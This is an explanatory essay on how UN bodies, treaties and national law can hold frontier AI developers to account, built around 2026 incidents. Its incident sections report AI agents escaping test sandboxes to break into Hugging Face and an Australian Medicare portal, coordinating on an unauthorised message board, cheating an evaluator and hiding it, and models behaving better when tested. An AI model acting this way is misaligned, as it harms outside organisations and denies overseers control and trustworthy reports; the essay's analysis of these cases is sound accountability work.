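# Holding frontier AI companies to account across borders: the UN's role and the limits of international governance so far

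## How a government or treaty can hold an AI company to account

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer questions in almost any field and, as agents, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few companies can afford the computing power to train one, and those that do are called frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered in the United States, although Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is in London. Most of the others, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese.

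The definition of a frontier AI system is a matter of convention. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group concerned with AI risk, defines it as a general-purpose system that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and could cause a catastrophe, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of property damage. Any fixed number of operations will become outdated as computing gets cheaper. The lists of frontier companies and of countries that can give them orders change more slowly.

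### What accountability means

Companies and governments use the word "accountability" freely, often as praise. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wrote in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". To assess whether the European Union lacked accountability, he defined it more narrowly as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

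Scholars disagree about whether the last part belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information. Besides fines, consequences can include a minister having to resign or bad publicity ending an official's career. They can also come from someone other than the forum. For example, an audit office that exposes waste usually cannot punish anyone, and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. By this test, an international body with no power to punish could still be a forum for AI companies if somebody with power acts on its findings.

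In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the definition to AI, with government regulators as one possible forum for a company, and also insists that there is no accountability without a sanction. His historical model is the Magna Carta of 1215. Under clause 61, four barons could bring a grievance to the king and demand redress, and a body of twenty-five could enforce the charter by armed force if he refused.

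Transparency falls short of accountability. A developer that publishes a long safety report gives the public useful information, but no particular body can send the report back and demand a better one. Responsibility is a looser idea. A company can be responsible for a harm because it caused the harm or had a duty to prevent it, even if nobody can call the company to answer. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. It overlaps with accountability, since a court hearing a claim is a forum in Bovens's sense, but it usually begins only after someone has been injured, and the claimant must prove what caused the injury. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes how the opacity of AI systems and the number of companies in the supply chain put claimants at a disadvantage. An article in Lawfare, a US legal publication, argues that liability law has a useful but secondary role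 in governing frontier AI, and that administrative regulation would be the better choice if only one were available.

"Accountability" is also an everyday word of praise. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people admire in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. A company's statement of principles can show the virtue, but the mechanism requires someone outside the company to hold it to account.

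The cases that follow, from UN panels to the ozone treaties, all face the same five questions:

1. **Whom does the rule bind?** It may bind states, companies or nobody.
2. **What must they disclose?** This is the account that the actor gives, and it can range from a summary to full access.
3. **Who checks?** Verification means checking by someone other than the party concerned that a commitment is being kept. Bovens has no separate heading for it, but a developer knows far more about its models than any outsider does, and a forum that has only the company's word has little to judge.
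4. **Who judges?** Some body has to decide whether the conduct met the rule.
5. **What follows a breach?** The answer may be a fine, loss of access to a market, a public rebuke or nothing.

### From treaty to company

A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that ratify it. Companies do not normally sign treaties or owe duties under them. *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Van Asselt, 2025) notes that states remain the primary addressees of international law. This is partly because international law developed through bargains that governments consented to. It is also because states control the police, the courts and the power to seize bank accounts, and international organisations have to rely on them for enforcement. The UN General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations. The Security Council can bind member states, but its sanctions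 also reach companies through national law.

A treaty reaches a company in stages. Governments negotiate and sign a text, which each state then ratifies by its own procedure. In the United States this usually means a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A state that does not ratify is not bound. The treaty must then enter national law. In Britain it has no force in the courts until Parliament legislates. Judges elsewhere can sometimes apply a ratified treaty directly, but a duty on a company to open its premises or pay a fine will almost always need a statute. The statute gives powers to a regulator or a court, which can then make demands that the company must answer. The process can fail at any stage, for example if a state refuses to ratify, passes a weak statute or has a regulator without engineers.

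A dispute over a Canadian smelter shows the full chain. The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company processed lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States signed a convention in April 1935 and exchanged ratifications that August. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to let a three-member tribunal decide the rest. Both governments promised to do whatever was necessary to carry out the result.

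The tribunal inspected the plant and in 1938 awarded a further $78,000 for damage up to 1937, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Two technical consultants spent the next seasons studying the winds with balloons and aeroplanes, according to the award, UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1941). They could require regular reports from the smelter and direct how it ran. The final decision put the plant under lasting controls, including automatic gas recorders.

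Trail does well on the five questions. The convention bound Canada and the United States, the smelter had to report on its operations, the consultants checked it with their instruments, the tribunal judged, and Canada paid. In effect, an international body had told a private company how to run its furnaces. But the tribunal had these powers only because Canada had granted them, for one plant and one neighbour, and the final award came almost six years after the convention was signed.

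### Host states, market states and everyone else

The state where a developer is based, its host state, can hold it to account without a treaty. The host state's regulators and courts can demand documents, search offices, forbid a release, fine the company and prosecute its managers. Nearly every frontier developer is based in the United States or China. The host state has more power over the developer than any other government does, but it may have the least reason to use that power on behalf of foreigners, because it gets most of the jobs, tax revenue and strategic advantage while part of the harm falls abroad.

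A market state is one where a developer sells its services. It can deny the developer access to its customers unless the developer obeys its rules, and the larger the market, the stronger the threat. The European Union is the obvious example, since it can fine a developer based anywhere in the world under its AI Act. Sometimes a company finds it cheaper to apply the strictest rule everywhere than to maintain several versions of a product, so the rule spreads without a treaty. Scholars call this the Brussels Effect, and Tran sees signs that the AI Act may have it. A market state has less power over a developer willing to leave, and over models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download from abroad.

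Most states host no frontier developer and buy too little to have leverage over one. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's openly available Llama models. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local law applies to the local firm, but Meta's legal position is unsettled. Holding a foreign developer to account can be difficult even for a rich country with good courts. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim never went ahead. It would have raised the questions of which court had jurisdiction and whose law applied. A court in a small state may well rule against a foreign developer, but if the company keeps no money or staff there, the claimant has to ask a court in the company's host state to enforce the judgment.

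### Soft law

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty often settle for soft law, meaning declarations, principles and pledges that carry political weight but are not legally binding. Soft law is quick to write and needs no ratification, but a government or company that ignores it risks only embarrassment.

A non-binding principle can become binding if legislators copy it into a statute or diplomats copy it into a treaty. Courts can also give a voluntary standard some legal force without any new law. In a negligence case, an American judge asks what reasonable care required, and a widely respected framework, such as the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, may serve as evidence of the answer. Between states, a principle usually becomes binding through custom, the unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The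 principle behind the Trail award became law this way. The non-binding Stockholm Declaration of 1972 stated in general terms that states must make sure that activities under their control do not damage the environment of others. By 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, treated that duty as part of international law.

Nothing forces this to happen, and governments can resist it. According to *Due diligence*, a guide from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, several states describe the parallel duty of due diligence in cyberspace as a voluntary norm, including Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada. France, Germany, Japan and several others regard it as binding.

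### When a state answers for a company

A state harmed by a foreign company may have a claim against that company's government. Under *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

Private conduct is generally not attributable to a state. A company's conduct becomes the state's own act if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, if the law empowers the company to act as an organ of the state, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. If a defence ministry ordered a developer to break into a foreign network, the state would be responsible for the break-in. Licensing the developer or buying its products would not be enough to make the state responsible for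 the developer's conduct.

The other route holds the government responsible for its own failure to act, not for the company's conduct. In the standard example, a private crowd storms an embassy, and the host state is responsible for failing to protect the building but not for the crowd's actions. The state's duty is one of due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states. A state that took proper care has not breached this duty merely because harm occurred. The Trail tribunal stated an early version of the duty, which applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and the evidence was clear and convincing.

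In October 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and sailors died. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ (1949) never established who had laid the mines, and it refused to assume that Albania knew of them just because it controlled the waters. But it held that a state in that position can be called on for an explanation and cannot simply plead ignorance. Because a victim can rarely gather evidence on another state's territory, the court also allowed proof by inference, so long as no reasonable doubt remained. Experts it sent to the coast could see and hear a blacked-out boat from a lookout post on a moonless night. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and would have come within about 500 metres of the shore, in a channel that Albania was watching closely. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, that it had failed to warn the ships, and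 that it owed compensation.

In July 2025 the same court, the ICJ, applied the duty to private industry in an advisory opinion on climate change. Van Asselt reads the opinion as meaning that a state can be in breach for failing to regulate a company, even if the company's emissions are not attributed to the state. National rules must cover private operators and be monitored and enforced. The opinion is not binding and concerns greenhouse gases, but its reasoning would also fit any other industry whose harm crosses borders.

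A state's duty to prevent cross-border harm is harder to apply to software. Outside observers cannot see a model break into a server, and if the developer does not know about the breach, a government cannot easily find out. According to Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, which cites reporting by Reuters, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It may also be unclear whose territory was the source of the harm, since a company may train a model in one country and run it in a second for a user in a third. Proving what caused the harm is also harder than with sulphur dioxide, which instruments can record, because the internal workings of a machine-learning system are difficult to follow (Marques, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace*).

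The content of the duty is also in dispute. The Tallinn Manual, an influential restatement of the law on cyber operations, recognises only a limited version. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations*, an analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, quotes a description of that version as having no duty to prevent or even monitor, a high threshold of harm, and an absolute requirement of knowledge. A host state could therefore comply by not looking for harm. In *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, Coco and de Souza Dias reject the all-or-nothing debate about a single cyber rule and argue that a patchwork of existing protective duties already applies. The limited version was also made with anonymous hackers in mind. A frontier developer seems closer to a smelter, because it has an address and a government that can regulate it in advance.

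Luo (2026) suggests that a government could start with cloud providers, which supply computing power and can identify their customers, keep records and cut off access. These companies have no general duty of due diligence under international law, but a state that has one could meet part of it by regulating them. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go much further and argue that the right to life and the precautionary principle already oblige states to regulate AI that might threaten human existence. Their argument requires precaution to be a general principle of law, but the United States has long treated it as only an approach. The International Law Commission may provide some clarity. It took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, according to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*.

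The ICJ can hear even a strong claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, as Britain and Albania did by special agreement over the mines. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. A country that wanted to sue either of them over an AI company's conduct would need that government's agreement, either for that case or in an earlier treaty.

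## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems. Most of the break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a developer runs a model without its usual safeguards and gives it hacking exercises to see how capable it is. The agents reached companies and government agencies that had never agreed to take part, including the Australian government, which heard nothing from the developer for 84 days.

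### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running tests that included ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws without help. The tests ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet. Around 9 July the agents began to break out. According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the US policy institute IAPS, the agents inferred that Hugging Face's servers held the answers to the test and attacked the company between 11 and 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted roughly 700 agents attacking over six days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

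Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July. The two companies first spoke around 20 July, according to a Reuters report summarised by SmarterX, a company blog, which adds that the FBI had received an alert. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face used a free Chinese model for its own forensic work because safety filters on the commercial models it tried first had blocked the analysis.

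OpenAI was probably not legally required to report the intrusion. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires such a report, and California officials said the case fell below their state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the European Union's AI Office, which judged the notice insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's definition of a serious incident covers the case.

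Hugging Face had no special right to an explanation either. Executives at other AI companies publicly called for one. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table, while the company promised to publish a technical report later. The 37-page report came out on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published a 91-page analysis.

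OpenAI chose both the investigators and the period they could study, 7 to 13 July, as Fortune noted. Three researchers worked at the company for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their findings, but the researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flagged, according to a summary by Pacifici (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The dates were a problem because they excluded the first signs of the agents' behaviour and the days after the attack when OpenAI had still not noticed it. OpenAI's own technical report describes agents using an internal system to communicate with one another as early as May. OpenAI also found that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

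### Anthropic, Meta and Google

According to TechSpot, Anthropic also searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found six in which its Claude models had reached the internet and compromised real systems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that the victims were three organisations, and it encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. The models had been told in their test instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had connected them to it. Anthropic called this a "failure of operational security".

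On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that it had discovered another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic agreed to a METR investigation of its own incidents on wider terms than OpenAI had offered. In its September assessment, Anthropic promised METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who could share confidential information. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, chose its own investigator, and either side could refuse to extend the agreement beyond eight weeks.

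Meta's case became public in August, when CNN reported that one of the company's models had hacked another company during testing. Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta found that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

### Australia and the five questions

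On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got round repeated access blocks on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal publishes aggregate figures on health spending. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that the agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Some reports, such as AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), date the breach to 18 July, but OpenAI places it in June.

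OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing old training and test activity because of Hugging Face. It did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, when it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a timeline drawn from the Guardian and TechCrunch, reports that staff read the email the next day but did not tell the national cyber agency until 15 September or contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly.

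Australia's criminal law applies to anyone who accesses a computer there without permission, but no rule clearly required OpenAI to report what its agent had done. The country's data-breach law places the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, and only where personal information is involved. It was not written with a company in mind that discovers its own agent broke into someone else's system.

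OpenAI therefore decided what to disclose and when. In its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is plausible, but an agency can check its own servers for damage without a complete account, and in this case it lost several weeks when it could have done so.

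Albanese ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). Australian investigators could examine the government's machines, but the agent's transcripts and training records belonged to OpenAI, a company in another country.

Australia's Parliament came closest to acting as a judge. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in early October. Anthropic also appeared. The committee looks a lot like the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability, since elected members from the affected country questioned a senior executive in public. But the committee cannot compel a witness who lives in California, so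 it depended on OpenAI's willingness to send him.

OpenAI responded to a public rebuke over the breach with an apology, new internal controls and an offer to help strengthen Australia's cyber defences. Albanese had raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. After the apology, he told reporters that the company had been constructive and open, and that Australia wanted to seize the benefits of AI, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). A country can threaten to shut a developer out of its market, but the threat is weak if its government wants the product.

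### Legal routes

Computer misuse law has a gap where AI agents are concerned. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and even its provision on recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, and a prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the agent to enter Hugging Face or Medicare. The agent itself does not count, because it is not a legal person. Lack of intent becomes a weaker defence once a company has seen its agents escape, although knowing that they may do so again is still different from intending it.

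Australian law might apply a little more broadly. TechCrunch reported in September that Australia would investigate whether the breach had broken the law, and Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, has examined how the country's criminal and privacy laws may apply to unauthorised access by AI. Australia's Criminal Code allows a court to find intention in a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, which could cover a developer that ignored warnings. But the Code also requires an employee, agent or officer of the company to have committed the physical act, and "agent" has its older legal meaning of someone authorised to act for another. It is an open question whether software could qualify.

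Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence without proving intent, arguing that OpenAI owed it a duty to contain dangerous tests and failed to take reasonable care. Causation is often the hardest thing to prove about an AI system, but it would be fairly easy here because OpenAI has published a description of what its agents did. A suit would also let Hugging Face demand internal documents, which none of the voluntary investigations allowed. Damages would be harder to prove, because an intruder that reads files and leaves may cause little loss beyond the cost of the clean-up. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California refused to treat unwanted electronic contact as trespass when it had not damaged the computer or impaired its working. Australia could also sue in a US court, but it would have the same difficulty proving damages over access to aggregate health statistics.

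The main treaty on computer crime is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which Australia and the United States have both joined. It requires its parties to criminalise unauthorised access only when it is intentional, so it has the same gap as national law. It also requires them to hold companies liable when a manager's poor supervision made an offence possible, but only if a human under the company's authority committed the offence for its benefit. The convention's rules on evidence are more useful, because Australia could ask the United States to preserve the agent's records quickly and hand them over for a criminal investigation, and US authorities could compel OpenAI to produce them. Australia could then check the company's account, provided that its police could treat the matter as a suspected crime and the United States did not refuse on grounds such as national security.

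China is not a party to the Budapest Convention, but a newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, may eventually bind it. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024. China and Australia were among the signatories in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign at the ceremony. The convention enters into force ninety days after the fortieth ratification, and by early 2026 only a handful of states had ratified it. Its offence of illegal access also requires intent. Unlike the Budapest Convention, it lets one party take another to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice without a new agreement, unless either has opted out. Such a case would concern whether a government had honoured the convention, for example by assisting an investigation, and the company would not be a party to the case.

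The remaining claim is that the United States, as host state, failed in its duty of due diligence. It would be hard to show that the US government should have known of the danger in June, because OpenAI had not noticed the access and the Hugging Face attack was still weeks away. A similar intrusion in 2027 would make a stronger case, because the government could no longer claim it did not know of the risk. The harm would probably also have to be more serious, since an international court is unlikely to treat reading some non-public spending statistics as comparable to years of sulphur dioxide on crops. The United States would also have to consent to the case.

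### The Scientific Panel's brief and the argument over voluntary disclosure

The UN's first substantial response came from its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who assess evidence on AI for governments. On 21 September the panel released a thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which examines the Hugging Face incident. The brief describes how, between May and July, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that should have stayed separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The brief treats this as evidence of misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended.

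The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave no probability or date for a severe loss of human control. It found only that stopping this episode does not show that people could stop a more capable system. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), also raises the possibility that states will have to treat AI safety as a shared security problem, not only a question of how companies are run, because a local failure could spread across borders. The brief makes no recommendations. Its account of the incident relies on the two companies' disclosures and METR's investigation, so the limits that OpenAI set on METR also limited the UN's work.

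Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical puzzle and neglected ordinary corporate liability. Their criticism of the Panel's emphasis is fair, although the Panel also wrote that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Misalignment and poor oversight are compatible explanations. If an agent has learned to look for ways out, the company that trained it and left a way open is more responsible for what follows.

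The companies can make a fair case for voluntary disclosure. Anthropic searched its records and published embarrassing results that no US law clearly obliged it to publish, and OpenAI found the Australian breach through a similar review. Both let outsiders examine at least part of the evidence, and other developers could learn from what they published. A developer that expects punishment for each incident it reports has a reason not to look hard for incidents. A first report also tends to be incomplete. In late July, almost six weeks after the Medicare breach, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face incident, Fortune reported. OpenAI could say this honestly because it had not yet found the Australian access.

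Critics answer that this lets the company with the most to lose from a disclosure decide its timing and scope. GovAI, a research institute, argues in its September policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that existing rules do not reliably bring incidents to light or get them investigated. It recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, where most of the 2026 cases occurred. Serious incidents would be investigated independently, and developers would have to preserve specified data and show that they had fixed the problem. GovAI accepts part of the companies' argument and proposes trying out legal protection for those that report early and candidly.

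GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to tell whose agent carried out an action. Hugging Face knew it was under attack days before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, and a victim that cannot identify the developer does not know whom to question. GovAI addresses its proposals to lawmakers in the US states and the European Union. A government elsewhere, such as Australia's, would have to write its own reporting rule and find a way to enforce it against a company in San Francisco.

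## The UN's scientific panel, Global Dialogue and human rights standards

When Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach, he was in New York for the yearly meeting of the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly could do little about the breach. Under the UN Charter, it can discuss almost any subject, recommend action to governments, convene meetings and create new bodies, but its decisions bind member states mainly on the UN's internal business, such as the budget. It cannot summon an executive or order a company to hand over records, and even a unanimous resolution would place no new legal duty on a developer in San Francisco. The Assembly has used its powers to create a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI.

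### From the Advisory Body to resolution 79/325

Both ideas came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts that Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit. Seven countries, all of them rich, had joined all seven initiatives, while 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

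The count became the main argument for a UN process, but it measures participation in the initiatives rather than power over developers. Italy had joined all seven, but its regulator relied on European data protection law when it forced ChatGPT offline there for several weeks in 2023.

The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries, among other lighter arrangements, but stopped short of proposing an international AI agency. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says the present Panel resulted directly from that advice. Governments committed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology that the Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future.

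Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the details, which took almost another year. The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called it a timely and substantive step, given how rarely governments were agreeing.

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), gives the Scientific Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The Panel must synthesise and analyse existing research in one summary report a year, and may add shorter briefs when it sees a need. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it cannot tell governments what to do about the problems it describes.

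The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and others, alternating between Geneva and New York. The resolution lists seven topics for it, one of which is the transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, run each session and write a summary. Only the co-chairs of the second session, in 2027, have to seek an agreed text, and they will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Compact, at which the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

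The resolution does not make either body a forum in Bovens's sense. Companies have no duty to attend the Dialogue, answer the Panel's questions or give it data. The Panel has no mandate to inspect a laboratory, investigate a complaint or rule that a developer has behaved badly. The resolution also limits both bodies to civilian AI, although armed forces can use the same frontier models as civilians.

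### Who sits on the Panel and who pays for it

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats. According to China Daily's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), its cultural and scientific agency (UNESCO) and its technology office reviewed the candidates. Guterres then proposed a single list, which the Assembly had to appoint.

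On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Despite the US objection, the Panel includes two Americans, as well as two Chinese members.

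Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The United Kingdom voted in favour and urged the members to publish rules on how they would handle evidence and disagreements. Company ties could cause similar trouble, since some members come from the private sector. The resolution addresses this only by requiring candidates to declare their financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members to keep those declarations up to date.

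The Panel has no dedicated budget. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources and invites voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The donors named in the first report are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. No AI company is listed. Voluntary contributions may still fall short, and the UN has little money to cover the gap. Guterres opened the press briefing on the Panel's first report by describing how member states fail to pay their dues in full and on time.

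### The preliminary report of 1 July 2026

The Panel's members first met in March and finished a report by the end of June. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told reporters they wrote it in about a month and a half. According to a UN transcript, she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" because 40 people from different fields had to agree on it.

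The report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that developers know far more about their systems than anyone else and largely design the safety tests they must pass. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. The report concludes that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, and contrasts this with the independent assessment of medicines and aircraft.

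The lack of access is more serious because models can increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may then behave better than in ordinary use. One possible check is a classifier that reads a model's internal activity to estimate whether it is being honest. An outside evaluator can run such a check on a closed model only if the developer grants much deeper access than a normal customer gets. So even a well-funded testing institute in a country without a frontier developer would need the company's permission to run the more revealing tests.

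The second group of findings concerns who controls the technology. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. Private firms produced 91% of notable models. The computing figures cover only known clusters, so they understate the computing power of any country that builds in secret, but no plausible correction would move the rest of the world far from last place.

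The report says that private firms decide internally about training data, safeguards and when to release a model, while most member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. It counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from statutes to company codes of ethics, and finds that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

The Panel had no better access to information from the companies than the governments it was advising. The Medicare breach happened thirteen days before the Panel published, but the developer had not yet noticed it, so no expert panel could have reported it. With a right to incident records, the Panel could have requested them once the company knew, instead of relying on published accounts for its September brief.

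Reporters at the launch repeatedly asked why the Panel would not make recommendations. One asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that policy advice would politicise the work and damage the evidence. An AFP reporter said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had also concentrated on describing the science thirty years ago, without success. Bengio replied that evidence gets distorted when it mixes with political preferences, citing the wrangling over the IPCC's summary for policymakers. Member governments approve that summary line by line, while the AI panel's members approve their own text.

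The report comes closer to giving advice than Bengio suggested. It says that action on AI agents is needed, that rules on liability and incident reporting need to establish who had control of an agent, and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for regular talks between developers and governments. But it does not name any company that should change its behaviour or any government that should make it do so.

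### How the Panel differs from the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate scientific review that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. More than a hundred experts contribute to it, about thirty governments nominate advisers, and the British government provides the secretariat. It focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel must also cover benefits. The panel's first report discusses farming, schools, minority languages and children's rights.

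The two reviews draw on much of the same evidence. For example, the UN Panel cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report when it says that assurance of safety depends on developers' goodwill. The reviews differ mainly in who appointed their authors and who receives the results. The Panel describes itself as the only standing UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI, and it reports to a body in which Barbados and China have equal votes. Neither review can require a company to provide unpublished data.

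### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a few days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from the civil society digital policy project CADE, gives a total of more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The Dialogue therefore did much to include countries that had been left out of such discussions, a problem the Advisory Body had measured two years earlier.

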